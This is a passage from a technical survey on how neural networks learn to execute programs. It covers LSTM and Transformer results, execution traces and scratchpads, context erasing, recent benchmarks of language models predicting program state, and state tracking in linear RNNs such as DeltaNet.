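| Copy, up to 55 symbols | 11 | 63 | 100 |
| Reverse, up to 55 symbols | 32 | 26 | 100 |
| Addition | 11 | 100 | 100 |
| Conditions | 21 | 66 | 100 |
| Full programs | 12 | 29 | 63 |

On full programs, character accuracy was 53 per cent for the LSTM, 71 per cent for the ordinary Transformer and 89 per cent for the Universal Transformer. The ordinary Transformer got seven programs in ten wrong and miscopied more than a third of the strings, even though it kept a vector for every input symbol. The Universal Transformer applied the same attention formula to the same kind of stored vectors and got more than twice as many programs right.

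### Two LSTMs and two copying scores

The LSTM copied with 99.8 per cent character accuracy in one paper and 78 per cent in the other. Storage capacity does not explain the gap, because a string of 55 digits contains only about 183 bits, and even an LSTM much smaller than either group is likely to have used could store that much.

Santoro and colleagues tried two sizes of LSTM with several kinds of connections and reported the best result. They also found that training usually went best when the network received its own predictions instead of the correct symbols, as it does during testing. Dehghani and colleagues do not give the size of their LSTM baseline. They trained their own model with teacher forcing, and if they trained the LSTM the same way, its training did not include continuing after a mistake. The two papers may also have used strings of different lengths.

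The second group's figures are consistent with a network that makes a mistake and does not recover. If each of 55 symbols were right 78 per cent of the time independently, about one string in a million would be perfect, but the LSTM copied 11 per cent of them without an error, so the mistakes must have been concentrated in some strings. The gap between the papers is also a reason to be cautious about the program scores, since a better-trained LSTM might have scored higher on those too. Comparisons within each paper are more reliable than comparisons between the papers.

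### Ten times the training length

Dehghani and colleagues also trained the networks on strings of 40 decimal digits and tested them on strings of 400 digits. Each table cell gives character accuracy, then sequence accuracy, in per cent.

| Task | LSTM | Transformer | Universal Transformer | Neural GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 45 / 9 | 53 / 3 | 91 / 35 | 100 / 100 |
| Reverse | 66 / 11 | 13 / 6 | 96 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
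| Addition | 8 / 0 | 7 / 0 | 34 / 2 | 100 / 100 |

The Neural GPU's results come from its original paper and depended on a special curriculum that the other networks did not have. On addition, the LSTM and the Transformer did no better than guessing.

The Transformer stores 400 vectors when the input has 400 symbols, so its failure on copying must come from how it finds the right entry. Vaswani and colleagues hoped that their sinusoidal position signals would work on sequences longer than those in training, but the copying score suggests that they did not, at least on this task. When Dehghani and colleagues trained the Universal Transformer, they started the position count at a random number to encourage the model to rely on the distance between symbols, which may explain part of its lead.

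Csordás and colleagues tested the role of position on SCAN, a set of short commands such as "jump twice" that a network must turn into a sequence of actions. They trained only on outputs up to a certain length. In earlier work on the same data, Transformers did far better when the tester supplied the correct output length and ignored the network's own end marker. Csordás and colleagues traced Transformers' trouble with stopping mainly to signals that mark a symbol's absolute position, and replaced these with signals for the distance between two symbols.

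When training outputs were limited to 26 actions, accuracy on longer outputs rose from 21 to 100 per cent for the Universal Transformer and from 29 to 61 per cent for the ordinary Transformer. With a limit of 22, both reached only 20 per cent, because the shorter examples left out combinations of commands that the test required. Sharing weights without changing the position signals raised accuracy by at most 2 percentage points and lowered it at six of the eleven limits tested.

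On several datasets, nearly all of these models scored 100 per cent on test examples drawn from the same distribution as the training data, so they looked almost identical. Zaremba and Sutskever had raised the same worry about their own test programs in 2014.

### Storage did not solve execution

The results suggest that memory was not the main obstacle in the program tasks. The ordinary Transformer had a complete record of each program but ran only 29 per cent of them correctly. Three of the networks of Santoro and colleagues could copy almost perfectly, yet they scored between 66.1 and 79.0 per cent on full programs. The improvements came from changing how the networks combined stored values, by letting slots attend to one another or by using a layer that can apply the same operation again.

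The evidence is limited because the networks were small and learned only from the programs, each group ran one set of comparisons, and neither design changed a single feature while holding everything else equal. The results date from 2018 and do not show the limits of later models. They do fit the structure of the task. In the first example from "Learning to Execute", the network must add 920 to 8584 eight times, then add 1500, then 7567. Attention can retrieve any of these numbers at any time, but the result of the loop, 15944, does not appear in the text, so the network has to compute and store it before it can do the next addition.

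A Transformer can store such a result only in the vector at some position, where a later layer can read it. Each operation that depends on the previous one takes at least one layer, and a sum with long carries may take several, so a fixed number of layers limits how many dependent steps the network can perform. The Universal Transformer is more flexible because it can run more rounds. It made no errors on addition or conditions, so its failures on 37 per cent of full programs probably came mainly from loops, which repeat the same operation up to 20 times.

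A Transformer can also store intermediate results in its output, because it attends to every symbol it has already written. In both 2018 studies the networks wrote only the final answer, so they had no written intermediate values, such as 15944, to read back.

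## Writing the intermediate values down as an execution trace

A network that can reread its own output can write down values such as 15944, the result of the loop in the first example from "Learning to Execute":

```
j=8584               j = 8584
j+=920               j = 9504
j+=920               j = 10424
...                  (five more rounds)
j+=920               j = 15944
b=(1500+j)           j = 15944, b = 17444
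print((b+7567))      25011
```

This is an execution trace, a step-by-step record of a program's run with the values of its variables. Each line follows from the line above it by running one line of the program, which takes at most one addition. The network has to find the right earlier line and do a small calculation without a mistake, many times in a row, but it no longer has to carry 15944 in a state or pass it from layer to layer.

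### Traces as training data

In *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, Reed and de Freitas (2015) trained an LSTM on traces instead of on inputs and answers. Their network has a memory of learned programs, each stored as a vector with a key, and does not read program text. At every step, the LSTM produces the key of the next program to run, its arguments, and the probability that the current program has finished. A follow-up paper, *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* (2017), describes each step as calling a subprogram, changing something in the environment, or ending the current program and returning to its caller.

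When one program calls another, the system saves the LSTM's state on a stack and starts the subprogram with an empty state. It restores the caller's state when the subprogram ends, so the LSTM has to remember only its place in the current program.

The intermediate values go onto a scratch pad. For addition, the pad has a row for each of the two numbers, one for the carries and one for the answer, with a pointer on each row. The network reads only the four symbols under the pointers. To add 96 and 125, it adds 6 and 5, writes 1 in the answer row, moves the carry pointer one place left, writes a 1 there and moves the pointer back. Then it shifts all four pointers left. The 2014 LSTM had to hold the carry in its state instead of on a pad.

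Reed and de Freitas trained the network to sort lists of 2 to 20 digits, with 64 example traces for each length. An ordinary LSTM given the same number of examples failed beyond 25 digits, while the network sorted lists of up to about 60. On longer lists, its pointers swept across the pad the wrong number of times, so the limit seems to have been counting rather than storage. For lists of 20 digits, 8 traces were enough for almost perfect sorting, while the ordinary LSTM needed more than 250 examples.

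On addition, the network trained on numbers of up to 20 digits and made no errors at any length tested, up to 3,000 digits. Most of this gain did not require a scratch pad. Reed and de Freitas also trained an ordinary LSTM on twice as many examples, giving it the two numbers digit by digit, lined up and starting from the right, and letting it write each digit of the answer immediately. It worked up to just over 2,000 digits. It had to remember only a carry, so much of the gain came from arranging the problem into small local steps. The drawback of training on traces is that somebody has to write a program that generates the correct traces for every task.

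### Scratchpads for language models

To get around the Transformer's fixed number of layers, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, left the network unchanged and changed what it had to write. They trained language models to write the intermediate steps of a calculation before the answer, in a stretch of text they called a scratchpad. For 29 + 57, the text looks like this, where C is the carry:

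```
2 9 + 5 7 , C: 0
2 + 5 , 6 C: 1        9 + 7 is 6, carry 1
, 8 6 C: 0            2 + 5 + 1 is 8, carry 0
0 8 6
```

They point out that a model can use more steps on harder problems and can look up earlier results by attention, so it does not have to keep all of them in its activations. Writing also rounds every value to a definite symbol, though the symbol may be wrong. In a Neural Turing Machine, a slightly blurred value stays blurred and the error can grow, but a written 6 is exactly 6 when the model reads it again.

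Models trained on sums of up to 8 digits without a scratchpad failed completely on 9 and 10 digits. With a scratchpad, accuracy on these longer sums improved with model size. To test whether the scratchpad helped only by giving the models more information in training, Nye and colleagues took a model trained with a scratchpad and retrained it to answer directly. The earlier scratchpad training gave no significant benefit, so the model needed to write out the steps while calculating.

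They then applied the method to Python programs. The model wrote each line in the order the program would run it, followed by the values of all local variables. On 200 short synthetic programs with small integers, loops and conditions, a model with 137 billion parameters got 20 per cent right when trained to answer directly and 41.5 per cent when trained to write the trace.

The results on programs written by people depended on the amount of training data. A problem counted as solved only if the model got the output right for all three test inputs. With 374 training problems, the model solved 10.3 per cent of the test problems when it answered directly and 5.1 per cent when it wrote traces. Nye and colleagues then had the model write about 17,000 more programs, ran them, and trained on the results. Direct answers fell to 5.1 per cent and traces rose to 17.3 per cent. Adding two more sources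 of traces raised the score with traces to 26.6 per cent. For single inputs, the model got 46 per cent of the outputs and about 42 per cent of the entire traces right, and it rarely reached a right answer through a wrong trace.

These scores cover only 212 of the 500 test problems. Nye and colleagues left out the others because each had at least one trace longer than the model's 512-token output limit. A trace has at least one entry each time a line runs, so a short program with a long loop can have a very long trace. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) also lists this growth as a weakness of scratchpads and adds that models use them less reliably over long sequences.

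### How much of the state to write at each step

In *What I cannot execute, I do not understand*, Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) compared ways to shorten the trace. They collected about 300,000 Python functions, ran each with several inputs, and trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter language model on the recorded runs. The full format lists every variable at every step, while the compact format lists only the variables that changed. With the dynamic scratchpad, the model sees only the program and the current state, writes the next state, and then discards the old one.

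A model that keeps the full history can work out some things from it, such as how far a loop has got. In the dynamic format, the model doesn't have that history, so the written state has to contain everything the next step depends on. If a loop runs over the letters a, b, a, the value "a" could mean the loop is at its first or its last letter, so Armengol-Estapé and colleagues had to add a count of the rounds completed.

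They tested the models on CruxEval, a set of 800 short Python functions whose output a model has to predict from the input.

| Format | Outputs right | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 49.3% | 1 |
| Full trace | 78.7% | 10.8 lines |
| Compact trace | 79.7% | 11.8 lines |
| Dynamic scratchpad, line by line | 73.3% | 8.3 lines |
| Dynamic scratchpad, instruction by instruction | 73.5% | 38.8 instructions |

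Small errors add up in these runs. The line-by-line dynamic model predicted 96.3 per cent of individual states correctly. Over 8.3 steps, independent errors at this rate would leave about 73 per cent of runs without a mistake, almost exactly the score in the table. The instruction-level model follows Python's bytecode, the smaller operations that Python translates each line into. It got 98.8 per cent of its steps right but needed almost five times as many, and ended with the same accuracy.

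On these short functions, both formats that kept the history did better, but the dynamic format did better on long runs. One test function repeatedly halves a number if it is even, or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and counts the rounds needed to reach 1. The dynamic models could follow runs of up to 14,000 steps on tasks of this kind because the text they had to read did not grow. Models trained to jump several steps at a time cut one such run to about 1,500 predictions. On CruxEval, though, jumping lowered accuracy from 73.3 to 60.8 per cent, since the model had to do the skipped work without writing it down.

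### Free reasoning against a full trace

*CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) scaled up training on traces. Its 32-billion-parameter Code World Model was trained on traces of more than 120 million Python functions, among other data. The traces use a compact format in which an ellipsis replaces every value that has not changed.

To measure the effect of the traces, the team trained smaller, 8-billion-parameter models with and without them. Adding traces raised the CruxEval output score from 44.6 to 73.9 per cent, but the score on a test of repairing bugs in real software barely changed, from 18.6 to 18.4 per cent.

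The team also compared four ways of answering the CruxEval questions, before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning. In that stage, the model practiced coding and mathematics problems with free-form reasoning in ordinary language.

| How the model answers | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output only | 67.8% | 66.6% |
| Output only, in the trace format | 59.1% | 58.1% |
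| Free reasoning, then the output | 83.3% | 94.3% |
| Full trace | 87.3% | 87.7% |

Both methods that write down intermediate steps did far better than the two that do not. The final model was about 94 per cent accurate with free reasoning and about 88 per cent with full traces, but reasoning took 1,164 tokens on average and a trace only 497. Traces were more accurate before reinforcement learning, so free reasoning's later advantage probably comes more from training than from the format. Free reasoning also lets a model check its work or skip irrelevant parts of a run, which a strict trace does not allow.

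In *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026) let the user choose which steps the model writes. Programmers use a debugger to pause a running program and inspect its variables. The paper's models, called neural debuggers, predict the program's next state for a given debugger command. "Step into" moves to the next line, even if it lies inside another function. "Step over" runs a whole function call and then shows the state. Other commands run to the end of the current function or to a chosen line.

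The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, predicted more than 90 per cent of next states correctly for each of the main commands and scored 83.2 per cent on CruxEval outputs. A command such as "step over" shortens the text by omitting everything that happens inside a function call, but the network then has to compute the result of the call in its layers.

The models can also run programs backwards, predicting a state that could have come before a given one. Many earlier states can lead to the same later state, for example when a program adds two numbers and keeps only the sum, so the model samples a plausible one. When asked for an input that would produce a given output, the model was right on 66.5 per cent of the CruxEval functions.

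### Erasing finished steps

Attention has no operation for erasing, so a trace normally stays in the context (the text a model can read) until the end. Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025), in *PENCIL*, added a rule for deleting text that the model no longer needs. The model learns to write three markers: one where it starts a piece of work, one between the work and its result, and one at the end. When the end marker appears, a fixed rule outside the network rewrites the context:

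```
earlier text + start marker + working + separator + result + end marker
    becomes
earlier text + result
```

The model can start one subtask inside another, as one function can call another. When a subtask finishes, only its result remains, much as Reed and de Freitas's interpreter discarded a subprogram's state when the subprogram returned.

A computation that takes T steps and needs S units of memory produces a trace whose length grows with T. Yang and colleagues prove that a Transformer of fixed size that can erase parts of its trace can carry out any such computation with a context that grows only with S. The model still writes a number of tokens that grows with T, so erasing reduces memory use but not the number of steps.

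The difference is largest for problems that require a long search with little to remember. In one test, the model had to decide whether a logical formula holds for every value of some variables and at least one value of the others. With 10 variables, a full search tries up to 1,024 combinations of true and false. Erasing cut the longest context from 151,661 tokens to 649. The search tree doubles in size with every variable, but the path from its root to the current branch grows by only one step. On a related problem that only asks whether some combination makes a formula true, the longest context fell from 13,804 tokens to 2,507.

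Erasing also improved accuracy. On formulas with 10 variables, small Transformers trained on full traces answered 73 per cent of the first kind of problem correctly and 50 per cent of the second, which is no better than guessing. With erasing, they got 100 per cent on both.

### MicroPy

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, combined erasing with execution traces of programs in MicroPy, a language that can express any computation given enough memory. MicroPy has procedures, conditions, recursion and objects whose attributes can change. It has no built-in arithmetic, so a program that adds two numbers has to work on strings of bits.

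At each step, the model reads the definitions in the program, the current values and the stack of unfinished calls, and writes one small change. The change is either a lookup, such as replacing a variable with its latest value, or a rewrite, such as replacing a condition with the branch it selects. The erasing rule then applies the change and builds the input for the next step. MicroPy has only a few kinds of lookup and rewrite, and Xu and colleagues generated random programs that covered them all, including rare combinations on the stack. No training program had a trace longer than 128 lines.

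The model is an ordinary Transformer with 10 layers and 59.5 million parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards. Xu and colleagues tested it on human-written programs, which looked very different from the random ones.

| Task | Programs | Longest run | Longest context | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy bits | 9 | 422 lines | 725 tokens | 100% |
| Flip bits | 9 | 572 lines | 774 tokens | 100% |
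| Binary addition | 9 | 2,365 lines | 1,514 tokens | 100% |
| Binary multiplication | 9 | 7,552 lines | 2,197 tokens | 100% |
| Check a solution to a logical formula | 36 | 628 lines | 1,398 tokens | 100% |
| Solve a logical formula | 180 | 5,020 lines | 2,091 tokens | 100% |

The longest run was about 60 times as long as any in training. It was also 18 times as long as the longest copying run, but its context was only three times as long. Erasing turns a problem of length generalization into one of repetition, because the model's input at step 7,000 is much like its input at step 70.

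The accuracy figures cover 224,708 single steps, and each test gave the model a correct starting point. This kind of teacher forcing raised the scores in "Learning to Execute", but it makes no difference to a run without errors.

The tests were also small, with bit strings of 2 to 10 bits and formulas of at most four variables. Xu and colleagues trained the model from a single random start, on updates totaling about 490 billion tokens. The model can't run a program whose current state exceeds its 4,096-token window, and its fixed vocabulary limits how many different names a program can use. Within these limits, the result is the clearest case so far of a network running arbitrary programs while an outside rule manages part of its memory.

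### How much memory deep nesting needs

The searches of Yang and colleagues also bear on a claim in *Beyond Accuracy* (Patil, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) that a model working on a nested expression of depth d must hold 2^d partial results at once. Depth here is the longest chain of nested operations, whereas nesting in "Learning to Execute" is the number of operations in a program. Patil, Kumar and colleagues tested seven language models on arithmetic problems that become harder in one respect at a time, including depth.

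This is true only for a model that evaluates all the branches at the same time. An expression of depth d can contain up to 2^d numbers, but a model can finish one branch before it starts the next. Take an expression of depth 3, which has eight numbers:

```
((1+2)*(3+4)) + ((5+6)*(7+8))

1+2 = 3              hold 3
3+4 = 7              hold 3, 7
3*7 = 21             hold 21
5+6 = 11             hold 21, 11
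7+8 = 15             hold 21, 11, 15
11*15 = 165          hold 21, 165
21+165 = 186         hold 186
```

The model needs the most values just before it adds 7 and 8, when it needs 21, 11, 7 and 8. That is four values, or d + 1. Each extra level adds one value, because the model has to keep one finished result while it works on the other half. At depth 10, it needs 11 values rather than 1,024. In the true-or-false searches of Yang and colleagues, the tree also grows exponentially while the context does not.

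The problems Patil and colleagues used to test depth need even less. Each has a single chain of operations, as in `3+7*(6+5*(2+5*(3+3*4)))`. Working from the inside out gives 12, 15, 75, 77, 385, 391, 2737 and 2740, with only one running result to keep at a time. A recurrent network reading from left to right would have to store the earlier numbers until it reached the innermost bracket, but that storage also grows linearly with depth, and a Transformer can look the numbers up.

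The models failed as depth increased, though the most resilient, Qwen3 235B, still got 17 per cent right at depth 8. Deeper problems of this kind also have more steps and often larger numbers, either of which could explain the failures. On a separate test of chains in which each step uses only the previous result, GPT-4o Mini's accuracy fell from 100 per cent at four steps to zero at five. The models had instructions to work step by step, so they probably didn't fail because they couldn't remember a single running number.

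The same objection applies to what Patil and colleagues call working memory. They asked models for sums of many small products, such as 6*7 + 5*3 + 8*4, and every model scored perfectly at 12 products and collapsed between 20 and 30. They conclude that the Transformer design sets a hard limit on how many results a model can hold, but a model that adds each product to a running total never needs to hold more than a few. Since a model with 8 billion parameters and one with 235 billion failed at the same point, the cause might also be a shared feature of the test, such as a limit on answer length.

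### When the rules of the language change

Zaremba and Sutskever could not rule out that their LSTM relied on memorized fragments, and the same question arises for models trained on enormous amounts of code. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2026) by changing the language. They gave 11 leading models formal rules they had written for a small version of C, together with a program to run.

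One version of the rules swaps the meanings of familiar symbols, so that the plus sign subtracts, the minus sign adds, "less than" means "greater than", and "and" means "or". Under these rules, a program that sets `x=8` and then `y=x+2` leaves y at 6. Another version replaces the operators and keywords with symbols from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script, so that their meaning comes only from the supplied rules.

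Under the normal rules, the models predicted the final values of the variables with up to 90 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell by as much as 40 to 60 percentage points when the rules changed and the programs became more complex. When the models had to write a full trace under the formal rules, only a few got any long traces right, and the best reached 35 per cent.

A model that simply applied the rules would do equally well with any symbols. The swapped rules are a severe test, however, because using the usual meaning of "+" even once spoils the answer, and a programmer would also make mistakes at first. The unfamiliar script splits into more tokens, which lengthens a typical short program from 81 to 142 tokens. The drop therefore shows that the models rely heavily on the usual meanings, but not that they cannot follow new rules at all.

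MicroPy was trained on random programs, so it could not have memorized typical ones, but the basic operations always had the same meaning. Despite its perfect scores, it might therefore do no better than the other models if the meanings of those operations were swapped.

### Larger programs without tools

CruxEval's functions have 3 to 13 lines, and the best models now score so high that little can be learned from the results. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (October 2026) tests models on 371 real Python and C++ programs, mostly solutions to programming contests. The models receive the source code and an input, and cannot run code or use other tools.

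Each of the 400 cases has four questions. Two ask for the final output of the same program, one for an input that gives a shorter run and one for an input that gives a longer run. The other two ask for the values of several variables during the longer run, one at a point inside a loop and one right after the loop ends. In one case, the short input is a string of 5 characters and the long input has 1,002, and the model has to give the values of three variables after 501 rounds.

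The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with missing answers counted as wrong. "Off" means the model's reasoning was switched off or set to the minimum, so it wrote little or nothing before the answer.

| Model | Output, shorter run | Output, longer run | Values inside the loop | Values after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, off | 46.2 | 32.5 | 7.5 | 11.8 |
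| DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| GLM-5.3, reasoning | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, reasoning | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Of the three models tested both with and without written reasoning, two could almost never give the values of the variables without it. This repeats Nye and colleagues' result on a larger scale, although the companies' reasoning settings differ and the test did not measure how much text each model wrote.

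Longer runs of the same program were harder. Across all Python cases and settings, moving to the longer input turned 528 correct answers into wrong ones and 147 wrong answers into correct ones. Longer inputs can also lead to larger numbers and different branches, so run length is not the only thing that changes.

GPT-5.6 Sol gave the right output for the longer run in 77.0 per cent of cases but the right values after the loop in only 63.5 per cent. In the case with 1,002 characters, the output is one of the three values after the loop. Part of the gap may arise because a model can sometimes find the output with a formula or by recognizing a familiar algorithm, without following every variable. The questions about values also require several correct numbers in a set format, so they are harder to answer correctly.

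The hardest group was 30 inputs to one routine from NetworkX, a Python graph library. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 6 of 120 questions correctly, but none of the 60 about values. The other models answered none correctly. This shows how far even a strong model is from simulating ordinary software without executing it, though one routine can't represent library code in general.

The researchers also measured how much each program had to remember, using the length of the run, the largest size its state reached, and the size of the state summed over all steps. After they adjusted for the model and the kind of question, none of these clearly predicted errors in the Python programs. Doubling the length of the run multiplied the odds of an error by 1.05, and doubling the largest state multiplied them by 1.02, but both effects could be zero. The summed size did not help predict errors either. The three measures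 rise and fall together, so their effects are hard to separate, and the analysis covers mainly contest programs. Still, it gives no support to the idea that these models fail mainly because a program has too much to remember.

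## Tracking variables that change and looking up values that do not

The length of a run and the largest size of its state count everything a program remembers in the same way, but programs use memory in two quite different ways. Some variables change repeatedly, and only their latest values matter. Other data, such as the entries of a list, never change, and the program has to find one of them again exactly as it was. The two short programs below, which follow examples in Merrill and colleagues' *Olmo Hybrid*, separate these demands:

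```
a, b, c, d, e = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4
a, c = c, a                      # now a=2, c=0
b, e = e, b                      # now b=4, e=1
a, e = e, a                      # now a=1, e=2
...                              # n swaps in all
print(a)

bits = [0, 1, 0, 0, 1, ...]      # m bits
i = 36
print(bits[i])
```

The first program tests state tracking, in which the order of the updates matters. If the third swap came first, `a` would be 2 after all three swaps instead of 1. Five numbers have 120 possible arrangements, so 7 bits are enough to store the current one, however many swaps there are.

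The second program tests recall. It requires no calculation, but the index comes after the list, so a network that reads the program once has to store all m bits to be sure of having the right one.

### Five variables and a fixed number of layers

A recurrent network suits the first program because it can keep the current arrangement in its state and update it at every line. A Transformer sees all the lines at once, but its number of layers stays the same however many swaps the program contains. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, explain the consequence in terms of logic circuits, which are networks of simple gates such as AND and OR. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest chain of gates, which measures how many steps must happen in sequence.

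The argument uses two classes of problems, TC0 and NC1. Circuits can solve TC0 problems with a depth that does not grow with the input length, using gates that take any number of inputs and test whether at least k of them are 1. Earlier work proved that a Transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0, provided that the numbers inside it do not become much more precise as the input grows. Circuits of two-input gates can solve NC1 problems with a depth that grows with the logarithm of the input length.

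Tracking the variables through the swaps is in NC1. A circuit can merge the first swap with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, then keep merging the results in pairs until a single rearrangement remains, which gives the final values. For 1,024 swaps, this takes ten rounds.

In the 1980s, the computer scientist David Barrington proved that tracking rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1, because every problem in the class can be rewritten in this form. If a Transformer of fixed depth could follow five variables through any number of swaps, TC0 and NC1 would therefore be the same class. Most researchers believe that the two classes differ, but *Olmo Hybrid* lists this as a conjecture.

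Barrington's proof needs at least five objects. With two, the answer depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even, so their order does not matter. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* uses the rearrangement of objects as its general model of state tracking because so many other problems reduce to it. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal show that following a chess game is equally hard if the notation gives only the starting and target square of each move.

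The limit applies to a single network that must work at every length, so it does not rule out success at a particular length. If each layer could do one round of merging, 10 layers would be enough for 1,024 swaps. Trained Transformers fail at far fewer swaps, so the theory cannot fully explain their failures.

A fixed-size state has the opposite weakness, since it is too small to store the list once m is large enough. This limit follows from the counting bound for copying and does not depend on an unproven conjecture.

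### A swap as a matrix

Ordinary RNNs such as the LSTM can track state, but training has to process their input one step at a time. A linear RNN updates its state with a matrix A and an added term B, both of which depend only on the current input x:

```
H_t = A(x_t) H_(t-1) + B(x_t)
```

Training can multiply the matrices in pairs, as the circuit merges swaps, so the whole sequence takes a small number of parallel rounds. Whether the network can track state depends on which matrices A it can form. In many state-space models, including Mamba, A is diagonal, so it only scales each number in the state. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal prove that these models are limited to TC0, like Transformers. In their experiments, neither Transformers nor two state-space models learned to track five objects with a fixed number of layers, while a plain RNN did so with one layer.

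DeltaNet uses a richer matrix, built from a key k of length 1:

```
A = I − β k k^T
```

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves the state unchanged. β sets how much the network erases along the direction of the key, and was originally between 0 and 1. Suppose the state holds two variables with the values 3 and 7, and the key is (1, −1)/√2, which points along the difference between them. The table shows the result for two values of β.

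| β | Matrix A | New state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | rows (½, ½) and (½, ½) | 5 and 5 |
| 2 | rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) | 7 and 3 |

With this key, the sum of the two variables stays at 10, and their difference is multiplied by 1 − β. A swap has to turn a difference of −4 into 4, so 1 − β must be −1. Within the original range, the network can shrink the difference to zero but cannot reverse its sign. The added term B cannot correct this, because it depends only on the input, and the values to be swapped are stored only in the state.

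The factor 1 − β is an eigenvalue of A, meaning that A scales vectors along some direction by that factor. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) extended the factor's range from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] by replacing β with 2β. The change adds no computation, and the state cannot explode because no factor exceeds 1 in absolute value.

A linear RNN of any fixed depth and finite precision provably cannot tell whether a string of arbitrary length has an odd number of 1s if all its eigenvalues are positive or zero. For example, suppose a one-number state halves its value and adds 1 whenever it reads a 1. Starting from 0, the state goes to 1, 1.5, then 1.75. After about 25 steps, a 32-bit number rounds to exactly 2 and stays there, so odd and even counts give the same state. If the state instead reverses its sign before adding 1, it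 alternates between 1 for odd counts and 0 for even counts, however long the string is.

Grazzi and colleagues trained networks on this task with strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 256. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the extension raised Mamba's score from 0.000 to 1.000 and DeltaNet's from 0.017 to 1.000. On modular arithmetic without brackets, DeltaNet's score rose from 0.314 to 0.971, but Mamba's rose only from 0.095 to 0.241. Mamba's matrices are still diagonal, so they cannot mix the numbers in the state.

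One DeltaNet update can express one swap. A rearrangement that moves all five variables takes up to four swaps, but a network that receives it as one symbol has only one update per layer to carry it out. A one-layer DeltaNet with the extended range fully learned the task when it involved only swaps, but every network failed before length 30 when it involved arbitrary rearrangements. When Grazzi and colleagues spread each rearrangement over four symbols, a five-layer DeltaNet worked up to about 50 rearrangements, or 200 symbols.

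### Learning from a Python session

In most experiments on state tracking, the network receives the correct arrangement as a training target after every step. Language models get no such help, because they learn by predicting the next piece of a text. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, turned the task into text by writing it as an interactive Python session. Each line rearranges some variables, and an occasional `print` shows the value of one of them:

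```
a, b, c, d, e = c, a, e, b, d
a, b, c, d, e = b, a, d, c, e
print(c)
```

If a, b, c, d and e start as 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the two lines leave c as 1. The model has to predict this number, so the printed values act as training targets. Siems and colleagues never print the whole arrangement, because the model could then ignore everything before the last print.

They first fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a Transformer language model pretrained on ordinary text, on sessions of 64 commands. When each command was a single swap, the model could no longer track the variables as the prints became less frequent. When each command rearranged all the variables, the model did not learn the task.

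They then trained three networks of about 280 million parameters from scratch on arbitrary rearrangements. The schedule began with sessions of 8 commands and a print after every command, and ended with sessions of 64 commands and a print after every eighth. It resembles the naive strategy of 2014, but it makes the training targets rarer as well as the sessions longer.

With 128 commands and a print after every sixteenth, only DeltaNet with the extended range tracked the variables reliably, unlike the original DeltaNet and the Transformer, and it did so in all five training runs. A line of Python takes several tokens, so DeltaNet can use several updates to carry out one rearrangement.

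In the successful network, one head appeared to track the changing variables. It was one of eight heads in the twelfth of 18 layers, and the only head in the network that consistently set β close to 2. When Siems and colleagues gradually forced β back into its old range in each head of that layer, one head at a time, accuracy fell only when they restricted this head.

### Hidden branches

In these sessions, the model can see exactly what every line does. Real programs also depend on things that are not in the text, such as random numbers, files or replies from other systems. Consider three variables a, b and c with the values 1, 2 and 3, and a program that keeps repeating two lines:

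```
if random() < 0.5: b, c = c, b
print(b)
```

After the first line, b and c are each equally likely to be 2 or 3. If the program then prints b and the output is 2, the swap did not happen, so c must be 3. A network can represent this with a table of the probability that each variable has each value. The output gives the value of b, so the network can write a 1 in the table for b = 2. The table still gives c a probability of only ½ of being 3, so the network has to rescale that entry to 1.

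The scaling factor depends on what is in the state, but the factors in a linear RNN's update can depend only on the input. The network therefore has to leave the entry at ½ and rescale when it produces an output. If the program keeps printing 2, the entry halves every round, to ¼, then ⅛. After about 150 rounds, it is too small for a 32-bit number, and the network has lost c. An LSTM could rescale at every step because its update is not linear.

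Siems and colleagues analyze a second representation, which assigns a probability to every possible arrangement, and find that it is even less stable. They note that uncertainty can also arise when a model skips a computationally heavy loop and guesses its result, or when it runs a program backwards, as the neural debuggers do.

The argument establishes how hidden branches can make a linear RNN fail, but not how often they do. It covers only two ways of storing the probabilities, and Siems and colleagues did not train a network on such programs. The problem disappears if the program occasionally prints every variable, because each print resets an entry to full size.

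### One task that needs both kinds of memory

A program can use a variable it has tracked to look something up:

```
bits = [0, 1, 0, 0, 1, ...]            # m bits
a, b, c, d, e = 36, 23, 12, 2, 56
a, c = c, a
...                                    # n swaps in all
print(bits[a])
```

*Olmo Hybrid* calls this state-based recall. Merrill and colleagues prove that a hybrid model, which combines attention layers with layers of a linear RNN, can solve it at every m and n. The recurrent layers can follow the five positions through the swaps, and attention can then look up one bit. Alternatively, attention can look up all five bits first, and the recurrent layers can then swap them.

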